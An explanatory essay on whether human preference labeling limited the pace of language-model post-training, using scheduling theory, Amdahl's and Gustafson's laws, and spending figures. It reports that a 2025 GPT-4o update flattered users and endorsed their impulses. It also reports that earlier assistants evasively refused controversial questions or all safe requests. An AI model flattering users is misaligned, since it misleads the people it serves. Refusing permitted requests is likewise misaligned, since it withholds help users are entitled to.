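# Was human preference labeling ever the bottleneck in post-training language models?

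## The post-training cycle, and what it means for one stage to set its pace

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a language model behaves and what it can do. Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given an opening about who was president of the United States in 2006, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

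From 2022, the standard way to bring about that change relied on human judgment. People compared two or more answers to the same prompt and marked the better one, producing a preference label. A separate reward model learned from these labels to score any answer, and the language model was then trained to produce answers that scored well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Laboratories repeated the process many times, usually with fresh labels, and people compare answers far more slowly than a computer cluster trains on their choices. The question is whether waiting for those labels limited how fast language models could improve.

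Labeling does not necessarily set the pace of a round, even though people do it by hand while the machines stand idle. Training and evaluation also take days, some work can continue during labeling, and a laboratory with money can hire more labelers. No laboratory has published a full account of where the time in a round goes. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert ranks the collection of human preferences among the most opaque parts of the process. People also use the word "bottleneck" for several different complaints about labels, some of which have little to do with time.

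### One cycle, from start to finish

A post-training cycle is one pass from deciding on a change to the model, through data, training and evaluation, to accepting or rejecting the result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became the template, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts (supervised fine-tuning). The resulting model's answers were good enough to be worth comparing with each other, and the cycle proper starts from a model like this.

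The team begins by choosing what to change. It may want the model to invent fewer facts or follow length limits more closely. One cycle often contains several smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many minor adjustments to ChatGPT's training separately, combines them into a single updated model, and evaluates that model for launch.

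Next, someone writes the labelers' instructions, which must define "better" for cases where good qualities conflict. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Partway through the project, they stopped asking whether an answer was potentially harmful, because labelers had to guess too much about how someone would use the text. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, trained them for the project, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A laboratory that buys labels from an outside vendor must first negotiate a contract, then agree on the instructions with the vendor.

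The team then has a model write two or more answers to each of a set of prompts (for InstructGPT, mostly real ones from users of an earlier version), so that labelers can compare them. Labeling therefore cannot start until a suitable model exists, and the team usually wants a recent one. Labels on answers from the model in training, or from a recent version of it, are called on-policy labels. Lambert counts the need for them as one of the two main challenges of preference data, along with the cost and complexity of collecting it. The schedule depends heavily on how strong that need is, since a team that could do just as well with last year's labels would not have to wait for new ones.

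Labelers then compare the answers. In the simplest form, a labeler picks the better of two, sometimes on a scale that also records how much better it is. Ouyang and colleagues instead asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers at once, "in order to speed up comparison collection". A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. The real gain is smaller, because comparisons from one ranking are highly correlated. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to feed in all the comparisons from each prompt together.

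The team then trains the reward model on the labels. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter language model, partly to save compute and partly because training a larger one could be unstable. Reinforcement learning follows. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the model drifts too far from where it started. The 31,000 prompts at this stage of InstructGPT carried no human labels. Because the reward model scores the answers in place of the labelers, this stage can run overnight.

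Evaluation again involves people. The main measure for InstructGPT was human preference, with labelers rating the new model's answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. A laboratory that stopped using human labels for training could therefore still spend days collecting them to find out whether the training had worked. OpenAI's 2025 account of ChatGPT updates describes more kinds of evaluation: automatic tests of mathematics, coding and chat; extensive conversations between experts and the model; safety tests that can block a launch; and finally an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares how they respond.

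Finally, the team decides whether to launch the model, reject it, or go back and change something. If the team accepts the model, the model can generate the answers for the next round of labeling, and the cycle starts again.

### What one label contributes

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives it in one line:

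$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the winning answer, y_l the losing one, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either. An answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the labelers' actual choices.

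A label therefore indicates only which of two answers should score higher. It contains no absolute grade (adding ten points to every score would change nothing), and the preferred answer may still be bad. A label has a larger effect on the reward model when the model had given that choice a low probability. The gradient on the score difference is proportional to 1 − σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice. This probability is 0.05 when the label confirms a 95% prediction and 0.95 when it contradicts one.

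Single labels are also noisy. The labelers whose choices trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, the reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Because each label carries little information, a team needs many of them, and Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. When labeling finishes therefore depends on how many labels are needed as well as on how soon it can start.

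### Four complaints about labels

Someone who calls labels the bottleneck may mean that labels take too long to arrive, that too few arrive each week, that they cost too much, or that they are not good enough.

Latency is the number of days between asking for labels and having them. Throughput is the number of labels per week. A vendor with a thousand labelers and a three-week queue has high throughput and poor latency; for a dozen trained colleagues down the corridor it is the other way round. For a batch of any size the two add up, roughly, as

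labeling time = wait before work starts + (labels needed ÷ labels per week).

The InstructGPT figures illustrate the second term. Divided among 40 contractors, 33,000 prompts come to about 825 rankings each. If we assume, for illustration, that each ranking took ten minutes, each person would need about 138 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Eighty contractors would need half as long, but adding them wouldn't shorten the wait before work starts. Lambert reports that buyers must book labelers for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and that they often can't simply postpone, because vendors plan their workforce the way laboratories plan the use of their computing clusters.

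Lambert's example of a smaller contract runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. A price like that may determine how many cycles a laboratory can afford, or whether it uses human labels at all, and many newcomers don't. But cost makes a given cycle longer only when more money would speed it up and the laboratory can't or won't spend it.

Poor label quality, too, lengthens a cycle only when the team has to throw labels away and collect more. Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out what they want. If the team keeps bad labels, the cycle takes no longer but produces a worse model.

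So only latency and throughput directly affect the length of a cycle. A laboratory may have good reason to complain about its labeling bill, but the complaint isn't evidence that labeling slowed it down.

### Critical path, exposed wait, binding constraint

Project managers faced this kind of problem long before language models. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) described a method they had developed for engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont. They drew a project as a network of jobs, each of which could start only after the jobs before it were complete. They then calculated the maximum time available for each job if the project was to finish as early as possible. If that time equals the job's duration, the job is critical, and delaying it delays the project by a comparable amount. A chain of critical jobs from the start of the project to its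 finish is a critical path. It is the longest chain of dependent jobs, so its duration is the duration of the project. Jobs that aren't critical have float, which means they can slip by some amount without delaying the project, though they may delay later jobs.

Kelley and Walker treated waiting for a delivery as a job like any other, so their diagrams can include the wait for a vendor's labels. But the diagrams assume that each job finishes before the next begins, and vendors tend to deliver labels in weekly batches. A team can train a trial reward model on the first batch while people are still working on the third. In Lambert's six-week example, the buyer hopes to see the data improving the model by week four or five, while labels are still arriving. A planner can show this overlap by splitting labeling into weekly jobs, but "labeling took six weeks" then no longer means that all other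 work waited six weeks.

The useful measure is the exposed wait, the part of labeling time when no other work the cycle needs can proceed. If engineers spend the first week of labeling building tests for the new model, that week is not exposed, because the cycle needed those tests anyway. If they then have nothing to do until the labels arrive, the rest of the labeling time is exposed.

A binding constraint is a step or resource that would shorten the cycle if it were slightly improved and nothing else changed. Labeling is a binding constraint whenever there is any exposed wait for labels. The definition covers only slight improvements, and the benefit of larger ones can run out. Suppose labeling takes 14 days, other work done at the same time takes 9, and the cycle can't continue until both are finished. Each of the first five days cut from labeling shortens the cycle by a day. After that,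 the cycle still has to wait for the other work, so faster labeling doesn't shorten it further.

A large laboratory may run several cycles at once, with different teams trying different changes, and then labeling throughput can limit the pace even when latency doesn't. If each cycle needs 20,000 labels and the vendor supplies 10,000 a week, the laboratory can complete at most one cycle every two weeks on average, however it staggers them. Latency delays the laboratory less when cycles overlap, because one team's labels can be on order while another team's model trains. But if the next cycle needs labels on answers from the model this cycle produces, the laboratory can't order them until that model exists.

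### Amdahl's law

The standard tool for estimating how much faster labels would have helped comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against the idea that the way to make computers faster was to connect many processors and divide the work among them. He pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went to managing data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. This overhead alone would therefore limit the machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however fast the rest became.

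Amdahl's paper contains no equation. The formula that people now call Amdahl's law is a later restatement of the argument, and Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, present it as the modern version. If a share p of the total time goes to one part of a process, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here 1 − p is the time that the improvement doesn't affect, and p/s is the time that the improved part now takes. As s grows without limit, p/s goes to zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). Halving Amdahl's 40% leaves 20% of the work sequential, so p is 0.8 and the limit is 5, the lower of his two figures. Hill and Marty conclude that speeding up a small part does little, and that the parts nobody improves limit the result.

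For a post-training cycle, p has to be the exposed wait as a share of the cycle's length. Using labelers' total time would overstate the possible gain, because some of that time overlaps with work that would still need doing.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose labeling takes 14 days, training the reward model 3, reinforcement learning 7, evaluation 10, and engineering and decisions 8. If the steps run one after another, the cycle lasts 42 days.

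Labeling takes 14 of the 42 days, or a third of the cycle. If it were instant, the cycle would take 28 days and the laboratory would work 42/28 = 1.5 times as fast, which is also what 1/(1 − p) gives for p = 1/3. If another model did the labeling in one day, the cycle would take 29 days and the speed-up would be 42/29, or about 1.45. Cutting labeling from 14 days to one therefore gives almost all of the speed-up that instant labeling would.

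If 9 of the 14 label days instead overlap with other work, such as engineering and preparing tests, labelers work as long as before, but the exposed wait falls to 5 days and the cycle to 33. Instant labels would still cut the cycle to 28 days, a speed-up of 33/28, or about 1.18. Labels that took nine days would give the same speed-up, because the other work takes nine days anyway.

| Labeling in the invented cycle | Exposed wait (days) | Length of cycle (days) | Cycles per year |
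|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, nothing else under way | 14 | 42 | 8.7 |
| 14 days, 9 of them alongside other work | 5 | 33 | 11.1 |
| 1 day, nothing else under way | 1 | 29 | 12.6 |
| Instant | 0 | 28 | 13.0 |

Better scheduling alone saves 9 of the 14 days that instant labels could save, even though no label arrives sooner. The calendar time a project spent on labeling therefore can't show on its own whether labeling was the bottleneck. For the same 14 days of labeling, instant labels could speed up the cycle by a factor of 1.5 or 1.18, depending on what the rest of the team was doing during those days.

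The example holds the other 28 days fixed, as Amdahl's law requires, but real teams adapt. If labels became quick and cheap, they might collect ten times as many or train for longer. The length of the other stages also varies a great deal. Lambert reports that the full reinforcement learning run for the open model Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days, four times as long as the example assumes (though that run used automatically checkable rewards). The longer those stages are, the less faster labels help.

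### Binding is not the same as large

In the 42-day version of the example, every stage is a binding constraint, because a day saved on any of them shortens the cycle by a day. But the reward model takes only 3 days, so eliminating it would make the cycle only 42/39, or 1.08, times as fast. Showing that a team sometimes had to wait for labels is therefore enough to show that labels were binding, which is a much weaker claim than that they determined the pace of progress. The two claims are easy to confuse. In the 33-day version, an engineer who spends five days waiting for labels can reasonably say that labels are holding up the project, even though instant labels would make the laboratory only 18% faster.

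The speed of improvement is the gain per cycle divided by the cycle's length, so a shorter cycle helps only if it doesn't reduce the gain too much. Suppose the one-day labels are somewhat worse than human ones, so that each cycle improves the model less. If they shorten the 42-day cycle to 29 days, the model still improves faster as long as each cycle achieves more than 29/42, or 69%, of its previous gain. For the 33-day cycle, which quick labels shorten to 28 days at best, the threshold is 28/33, or 85%. The better a team already is at working while it waits for labels, the less quality it can give up to end the wait. An extra week of careful labeling in the 42-day cycle would also speed up improvement if it raised the gain per cycle by more than a sixth.

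The gain can even be negative. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks come from ordinary use, so collecting them doesn't require booking a vendor or training contractors. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and the automatic evaluations and the A/B test were favorable. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The new model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The rollout finished on April 25, and on April 28 the company began to restore the previous version. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the clicks had probably made things worse because users sometimes favor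 agreeable answers. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates, which will tend to lengthen those cycles.

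## The case that waiting for human labels set the pace

In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described a way to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A model compares pairs of answers against a short list of written principles, and its choices replace the labelers' choices. One of the four motives given for developing the method was "to reduce iteration time by obviating the need to collect new human feedback labels" whenever the objective changed. The other three were to have AI help supervise AI, to get rid of evasive answers, and to make the rules behind a model's behavior readable.

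The last few words limit Bai and colleagues' claim about delay to cases where researchers change what they want the model to do. A team that has the same objective but tries a new training algorithm can often keep using its existing labels.

### The changed-objective argument

A preference label records which answer someone chose under a particular set of instructions. Suppose a team asks labelers to choose the less harmful answer, and they judge flat refusals to be the least harmful. A reward model trained on their choices will score flat refusals highly. If the team later decides that the assistant should explain its objections instead, training on those labels will reinforce the wrong behavior.

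Each time a team changes its training objective, it needs a new round of labels. It first has to write new instructions, retrain labelers who are used to the old ones, and check that they have understood. It can't train on the new objective until it has enough new labels. On this view, a team that frequently changes its objective spends much of its time waiting.

Something similar happened at Anthropic. For the company's earlier assistant, researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues thought this had probably produced a lot of data favoring evasiveness. That assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable query it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. By late 2022 the researchers wanted to avoid evasiveness, so they told the workers who compared finished models to prefer a thoughtful answer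 over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. But their human harmlessness labels for training still came from the earlier period, so the human-feedback model in their comparison had learned from labels for an objective they had abandoned.

The AI-labeled models were also flawed, because they could respond too harshly to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers, and the behavior seemed to improve. This is the kind of revision that should be quick without the wait for human labels, but Bai and colleagues judged the improvement only qualitatively and didn't report how long the revision took.

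### What happens when a refusal rule changes

OpenAI has published a more detailed account of what relabeling involves. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, consider a chatbot that a company periodically retrains to match an updated behavior policy. They warn that safety labels go out of date as guidelines change, and that repairing them often means relabeling or collecting new data, which is "expensive and time consuming". Their alternative keeps a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and adds a score based on written rules:

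$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here p is the prompt, c is the model's answer, and R_rm is the ordinary reward model's score. Most of the features φ_i are a language model grader's estimates of the probability that some simple statement about the answer is true (for example, that it contains a short apology). The weights w_i are fitted so that answers ranked higher under the rules also get higher total scores.

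In one of their experiments, some labelers ranking answers to users who had mentioned self-harm favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. Suppose the company decides that such answers should gently encourage the user to seek help, without giving a phone number.

With human labels, the researchers first agree on the wording of the policy and turn it into a scoring guide. The labelers in this study rated four answers per prompt from 1 to 7, so the guide needs examples showing how many points to deduct for a phone number. The researchers then brief the labelers and audit a sample of ratings every week for signs of gaps in the instructions. In the study's training set, 513 prompts called for this gentler kind of refusal, which makes 2,052 answers to rate. At an assumed five minutes each, ten labelers would finish in a little over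 two working days. Most of the delay would therefore come from the other steps. A misunderstanding discovered only in the weekly audit could cause a longer delay than all the rating.

Researchers using a written rule also start by agreeing on its wording. They then write a statement for the grader to check, such as "the answer provides resources." They label some examples by hand and adjust the grader's prompt until it classifies them accurately, which often takes a few rounds. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 answers in all, 118 of them for gentle refusals. Refitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Reinforcement learning and evaluation follow, as they do with human labels.

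The gap should widen when a mistake is found late. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on their human safety labels refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the safe training prompts included a badly rated refusal, so the reward model had mostly seen refusals that labelers rated well. The researchers discovered this only after reinforcement learning. They say that correcting such a mistake in a written rule is generally much faster than collecting human data again, but they don't report how long either takes. For their own model, they replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and trained again, without collecting new human data.

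### OpenAI's claims about speed

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company's public post about the method, briefly makes the same argument, that if safety policies change, existing feedback may be outdated and the company may need more. Rules, by contrast, allow quick updates "without the need for extensive retraining". That can only be true of the reward, because the rules act during reinforcement learning and the language model has to repeat that stage before a new rule can change its behavior.

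OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) reports that using GPT-4 reduces the time needed for a policy change "from months to hours". The figure is for changes to an online platform's rules on what users may post, not for training a language model. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples, which GPT-4 then labels without seeing their answers. The experts study the disagreements, clarify the guideline and repeat the process until they are satisfied.

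This loop includes no reinforcement learning or launch evaluation, so the figure doesn't apply to a post-training cycle. At most, it suggests how quickly writing a policy and labeling examples might go within a cycle. Even there, the "months" include developing the policy as well as labeling, and the post gives no dated example of a policy that once took months and later took hours.

Lilian Weng, who co-wrote both the moderation post and the paper on rule-based rewards, said in an interview for VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*, "We spend a lot of time discussing the nuances of the policy," and that by the end the policy may have changed. This supports the case for written rules in one way, because if policy changes faster than labelers can follow, human labels are always somewhat out of date. But discussing policy is separate from labeling,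 and a team also has to do it before writing rules for a model. Weng said that once instructions for people are precise enough, they amount to the same rules OpenAI gives a model. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy. Starting the comparison after that agreement makes the saving look like a larger share of the total than it is.

### How much has to be redone

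A change of objective usually affects only some of the labels. Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and used AI labels only for harmlessness. In OpenAI's study, human safety labels made up about 1% of the reward model's data. A new refusal policy would not affect the other 99%, and the safety labels would be quicker to replace than the full set. The team would still need to replace them, because that 1% was enough to produce the model that refused everything.

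Old labels seem to cause trouble after a policy changes. Mu and colleagues trained one model on outdated safety data, and it refused too many safe requests. When it should have refused outright, it never did so in the style the current policy required, while a model trained on current human labels did 94% of the time. However, adding the written rules to the reward model trained on the old labels raised the figure to 75% and cut unnecessary refusals by about ten percentage points. The team could correct for much of what was wrong with the old labels without collecting new ones.

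A lab can also keep the old prompts and answers and replace only the judgments. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a model picked the five most relevant safety rules for each pair of answers in a public Anthropic dataset, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting new labels. People could also re-judge old answers, but they would still need new instructions and time.

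The claim that people need retraining holds up fairly well. The labelers in OpenAI's study knew the policies and had worked on similar prompts for several months, but the researchers still had to explain, with concrete examples, what they meant by "diverse" answers. It is unclear how much of the time this took delayed the rest of the work.

The argument also depends on how often objectives change, which neither Bai and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues report. If labeling adds three weeks to a training cycle and a laboratory revises its refusal policy twice a year, written rules save six weeks a year. If the laboratory revises the policy every cycle, they save three weeks per cycle, a much bigger effect.

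A new objective can also require new human labels for evaluation, even when AI feedback supplies all the training labels. Bai and colleagues evaluated 24 versions of their models by collecting more than 18,000 comparisons from crowdworkers, who were given the new instructions about evasiveness.

### Experiments that nobody ran

Slow labels may have done more harm by discouraging experiments than by delaying the ones that went ahead. Bai and colleagues wrote that by doing without human feedback "our methods lower the barrier to experimentation". They suggested generating labels along dozens of behavioral axes, training reward models on them, and studying how those models' preferences were correlated. A researcher studying whether caution correlates with flattery could hardly order a large batch of human labels for every trait. Project schedules don't include experiments that nobody started,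 so applying Amdahl's law to real schedules will miss this loss.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, had raised a similar objection in computing. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three engineering and physics problems on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential. For shares in that range Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 times, but the Sandia group reported 1,016 to 1,021 times. The difference lies in what they held fixed. Amdahl's formula assumes that people run the same problem on the faster machine. Gustafson observed that they run a bigger one, with a finer grid or more time steps, and let it take about as long as before. If s′ and p′ are the sequential and parallel shares of the time on the new machine, and N is the number of processors, then

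$$\text{scaled speedup} = s' + p'N$$

In the invented 42-day cycle from the previous section, cutting labeling from 14 days to one gave a speed-up of 1.45. A team that behaved like Gustafson's users would keep labeling for 14 days and get 14 times as many labels. Labeling would still take a third of the cycle, so the scaled speed-up would be 2/3 + 14/3, or about 5.3. The same work would have taken 224 days at the old labeling speed.

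That number measures work done, and the model won't be 5.3 times better. Returns diminish as a team adds labels for the same objective. If the team uses the labels for 14 different objectives instead, each may need its own reinforcement learning run and evaluation. Gustafson's formula assumes that the rest of the job doesn't grow with the problem, but here it would.

The experiment on dozens of axes largely avoids this difficulty because it stops at the reward model. With the same invented durations, one axis takes 17 days with human labels (14 for labeling and 3 for training) but 4 days when labeling takes one day, which is more than four times as fast. Human labeling takes over 80% of the time here, compared with a third of the full cycle. Researchers exploring what a model might be trained to prefer would have felt the wait for labels far more than a team preparing a release, which may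 partly explain why the complaint appears so often in research papers.

Anthropic ran part of this program within a year. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, expected the method to let them "quickly explore different AI training incentives and traits". They used AI labels to discourage five traits, including a stated desire for power and a tendency to seek risk. The researchers wrote four principles for each trait, and models wrote the questions and answers and judged the answers. The researchers then tried replacing the specific principles with a general one about doing what is best for humanity. It's hard to imagine a company commissioning several rounds of crowdwork for this, which counts in favor of the argument. But the researchers covered five traits, not dozens, and pooled them in a single reward model instead of training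 one for each and comparing them.

Experiments on training algorithms gain less from quick training labels. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator that replaces human labelers with language models so that researchers could "rapidly iterate" on methods. To check it, they ranked eleven methods in simulation and with real human feedback, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. But the human-feedback experiments used only one set of 10,000 labeled pairs for training. The methods could share these labels because they had the same objective, so only the evaluation needed new judgments for each method.

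Gustafson's point also makes the view harder to test. A laboratory that gets labels faster may attempt more in each cycle, so it can gain even if its cycles are as long as before. To see the gain, an outsider would need to know how many objectives the laboratory tried before and after the change, and how many were worth trying.

### Nobody timed the saving

None of these papers compares how long the same cycle takes with and without human labels. Bai and colleagues give each of their other three motives its own subsection, but not iteration time. Anthropic's April 2023 policy memo, *Constitutional AI*, describes the method as "much less time- and resource-intensive" than collecting tens of thousands of human labels, but gives no figures. Mu and colleagues time only the fitting of the weights. Dubois and colleagues put a price on their simulated labels ($6 per thousand, about a fiftieth of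 the human cost), but that doesn't measure the time saved.

People who propose a replacement for human labels have a reason to stress how slow human labeling is. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) list faster label collection among the benefits of AI feedback, but they estimate only the cost saving, at more than tenfold. They also call AI labeling and reward model training "time consuming" when they introduce a variant that skips both.

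Some papers call labeling a bottleneck even though their own results suggest otherwise. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the RLHF recipe to an agent in a video game and wrote that human labeling time is "often the main bottleneck". Their reward model reached 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons, which they estimated would take a person less than an hour. The reinforcement learning that followed used about a day's worth of gameplay. This shows that researchers could repeat the claim as common knowledge without checking it against their own case, but not that labeling was quick for language models, since steering a character to one of three launch pads is a far simpler objective than being a good assistant.

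The testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI deserves more weight because both had run large labeling operations. Both also acted on their complaints about human labeling. OpenAI reports using rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, says that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. But lower cost and closer control over behavior would be reason enough to adopt these methods, and Anthropic's 2023 memo also says that they spare crowdworkers from reading offensive material. The companies' continued use of these methods therefore can't show how much time human labels had been taking.

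## The case that labels were a minor or short-lived limit

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks people overrate how much human-made data has driven AI progress. He argued this in the August 2026 episode *Ryan Greenblatt* of the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suspected that data from human experts lay behind most recent progress. Greenblatt has since estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on having human experts label or make individual data points were fixed at about $100 million a year.

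This is an informed guess, and it covers much more than preference labels. Expert data also includes worked solutions for a model to imitate and reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are practice tasks with a way to grade the model's attempts.

### Greenblatt's reasons

The first is that companies spend far more on researchers, and especially on compute for experiments, than on human data. On the podcast he guessed that compute costs 10 to 20 times as much as data, depending on the company.

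He also distinguishes making data from researching how to make it. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for pretraining, is better than the older OpenWebText because researchers learned how to filter web pages, which they could do while understanding almost nothing about individual pages. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, later measured how much such work matters by training small models on combinations of datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times as efficient. This might seem to support Patel's side of the argument, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he attributed the gains mainly to better filtering and synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in any other subject. The experiment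 covered only pretraining, so it provides little evidence about preference labels, but it does show that data can matter a great deal without labelers mattering much.

Greenblatt's third reason is that AI speeds up data work more than most other work. He thinks RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better what to build and have models do much of the building. He proposed comparing a model post-trained with current methods and very few human experts to one post-trained with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the current methods to do quite well. But in his comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 builds the current pipeline, and that model had already learned from whatever human data Anthropic had bought.

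Finally, he thinks that most labeling takes decent general judgment, not more expertise than the model has, and that skills carry over between subjects. Anthropic doesn't seem to hire large numbers of mathematicians or security experts as labelers, yet its models keep improving at mathematics and hacking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because automatic checks work well in those subjects. His podcast example of essay writing is more relevant to preference labels, because it has also improved and is hard to check automatically.

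Several of these reasons depend on capable models to do the work, so they apply much better to 2026 than to 2022. Patel argued that improving GPT-3.5 at coding without human experts would have been very difficult. Greenblatt's answer was about Mythos and later systems, so he may be right about the recent growth in data spending even if Patel is right about 2022.

### How deep a cut the cap would be

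Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, has compiled spending figures for Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. It took the Anthropic figures from press reports and the others from documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed their shares.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
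|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (included under staff) | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

None of the three has a separate line for human data. If Anthropic's research compute cost 10 to 20 times as much as its human data, the data cost between $205 million and $410 million in 2025. A limit of $100 million would then have cut that spending by half to three quarters. Greenblatt considered a similar cut on the podcast, where he said undoing the last two doublings of expert data would not make a huge difference.

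The same limit could be much more severe for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter. If the ratio had held, human data would cost $2 billion to $4 billion a year, and the limit would remove at least 95% of that spending. Greenblatt thinks data spending is growing more slowly than compute spending, so the real cut would probably be smaller, but data spending may still be growing fast. Barber and Denain, in *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year.

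What little is known about OpenAI fits Greenblatt's account. The company expected to spend $500 million acquiring training data in one year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. That is under 3% of the $19.18 billion that TechSpot reports OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, though the figures may cover different years. Staff also cost more than data. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's staff compensation at about $1 billion for August to December 2025 alone.

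### Cheap inputs can still be essential

Patel replied to the spending argument that oil is about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. He also thought companies spend more on compute partly because it is easier to buy in quantity.

The oil example shows why a small share of the budget can mislead. It gives a fair idea of what a small cut would do, but the effect of a large one depends on whether anything can take the missing input's place. Economists often start with a Cobb–Douglas function, which assumes that inputs can replace each other fairly well:

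$$\text{progress} \propto K^{1-b}\,D^{\,b}$$

Here D is spending on human data and K is spending on compute, leaving other costs aside. A company that divides its spending to maximize progress will put a share b into data. If it spends ten times as much on compute as on data, b is 1/11. Cutting data spending by three quarters then multiplies progress by 0.25^(1/11), or about 0.88, so progress is 12% slower. At a ratio of 20 to 1, it is 6% slower. On these assumptions, both slowdowns are well below Greenblatt's 25%.

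If every unit of compute instead needed a fixed amount of human data, the same cut would make progress 75% slower, because three quarters of the compute would have no data to use. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue for something closer to this. They expected a laboratory to spend about $2,400 of compute on each RL task over the task's lifetime, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, with the task used five times. They say that spending only $100 to make such a task would waste most of the compute, so laboratories should raise spending on tasks and compute together. They work at Mechanize, which builds RL environments and would benefit if laboratories took this advice. They don't estimate how much worse the cheaper tasks would make a model.

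Greenblatt's case therefore depends on how well models and better methods can replace human experts. The comparison with oil is stronger when these substitutes are worse, and they were much worse in 2022, when models could do far less of the work of making and judging data.

### The estimate that human data costs more than compute

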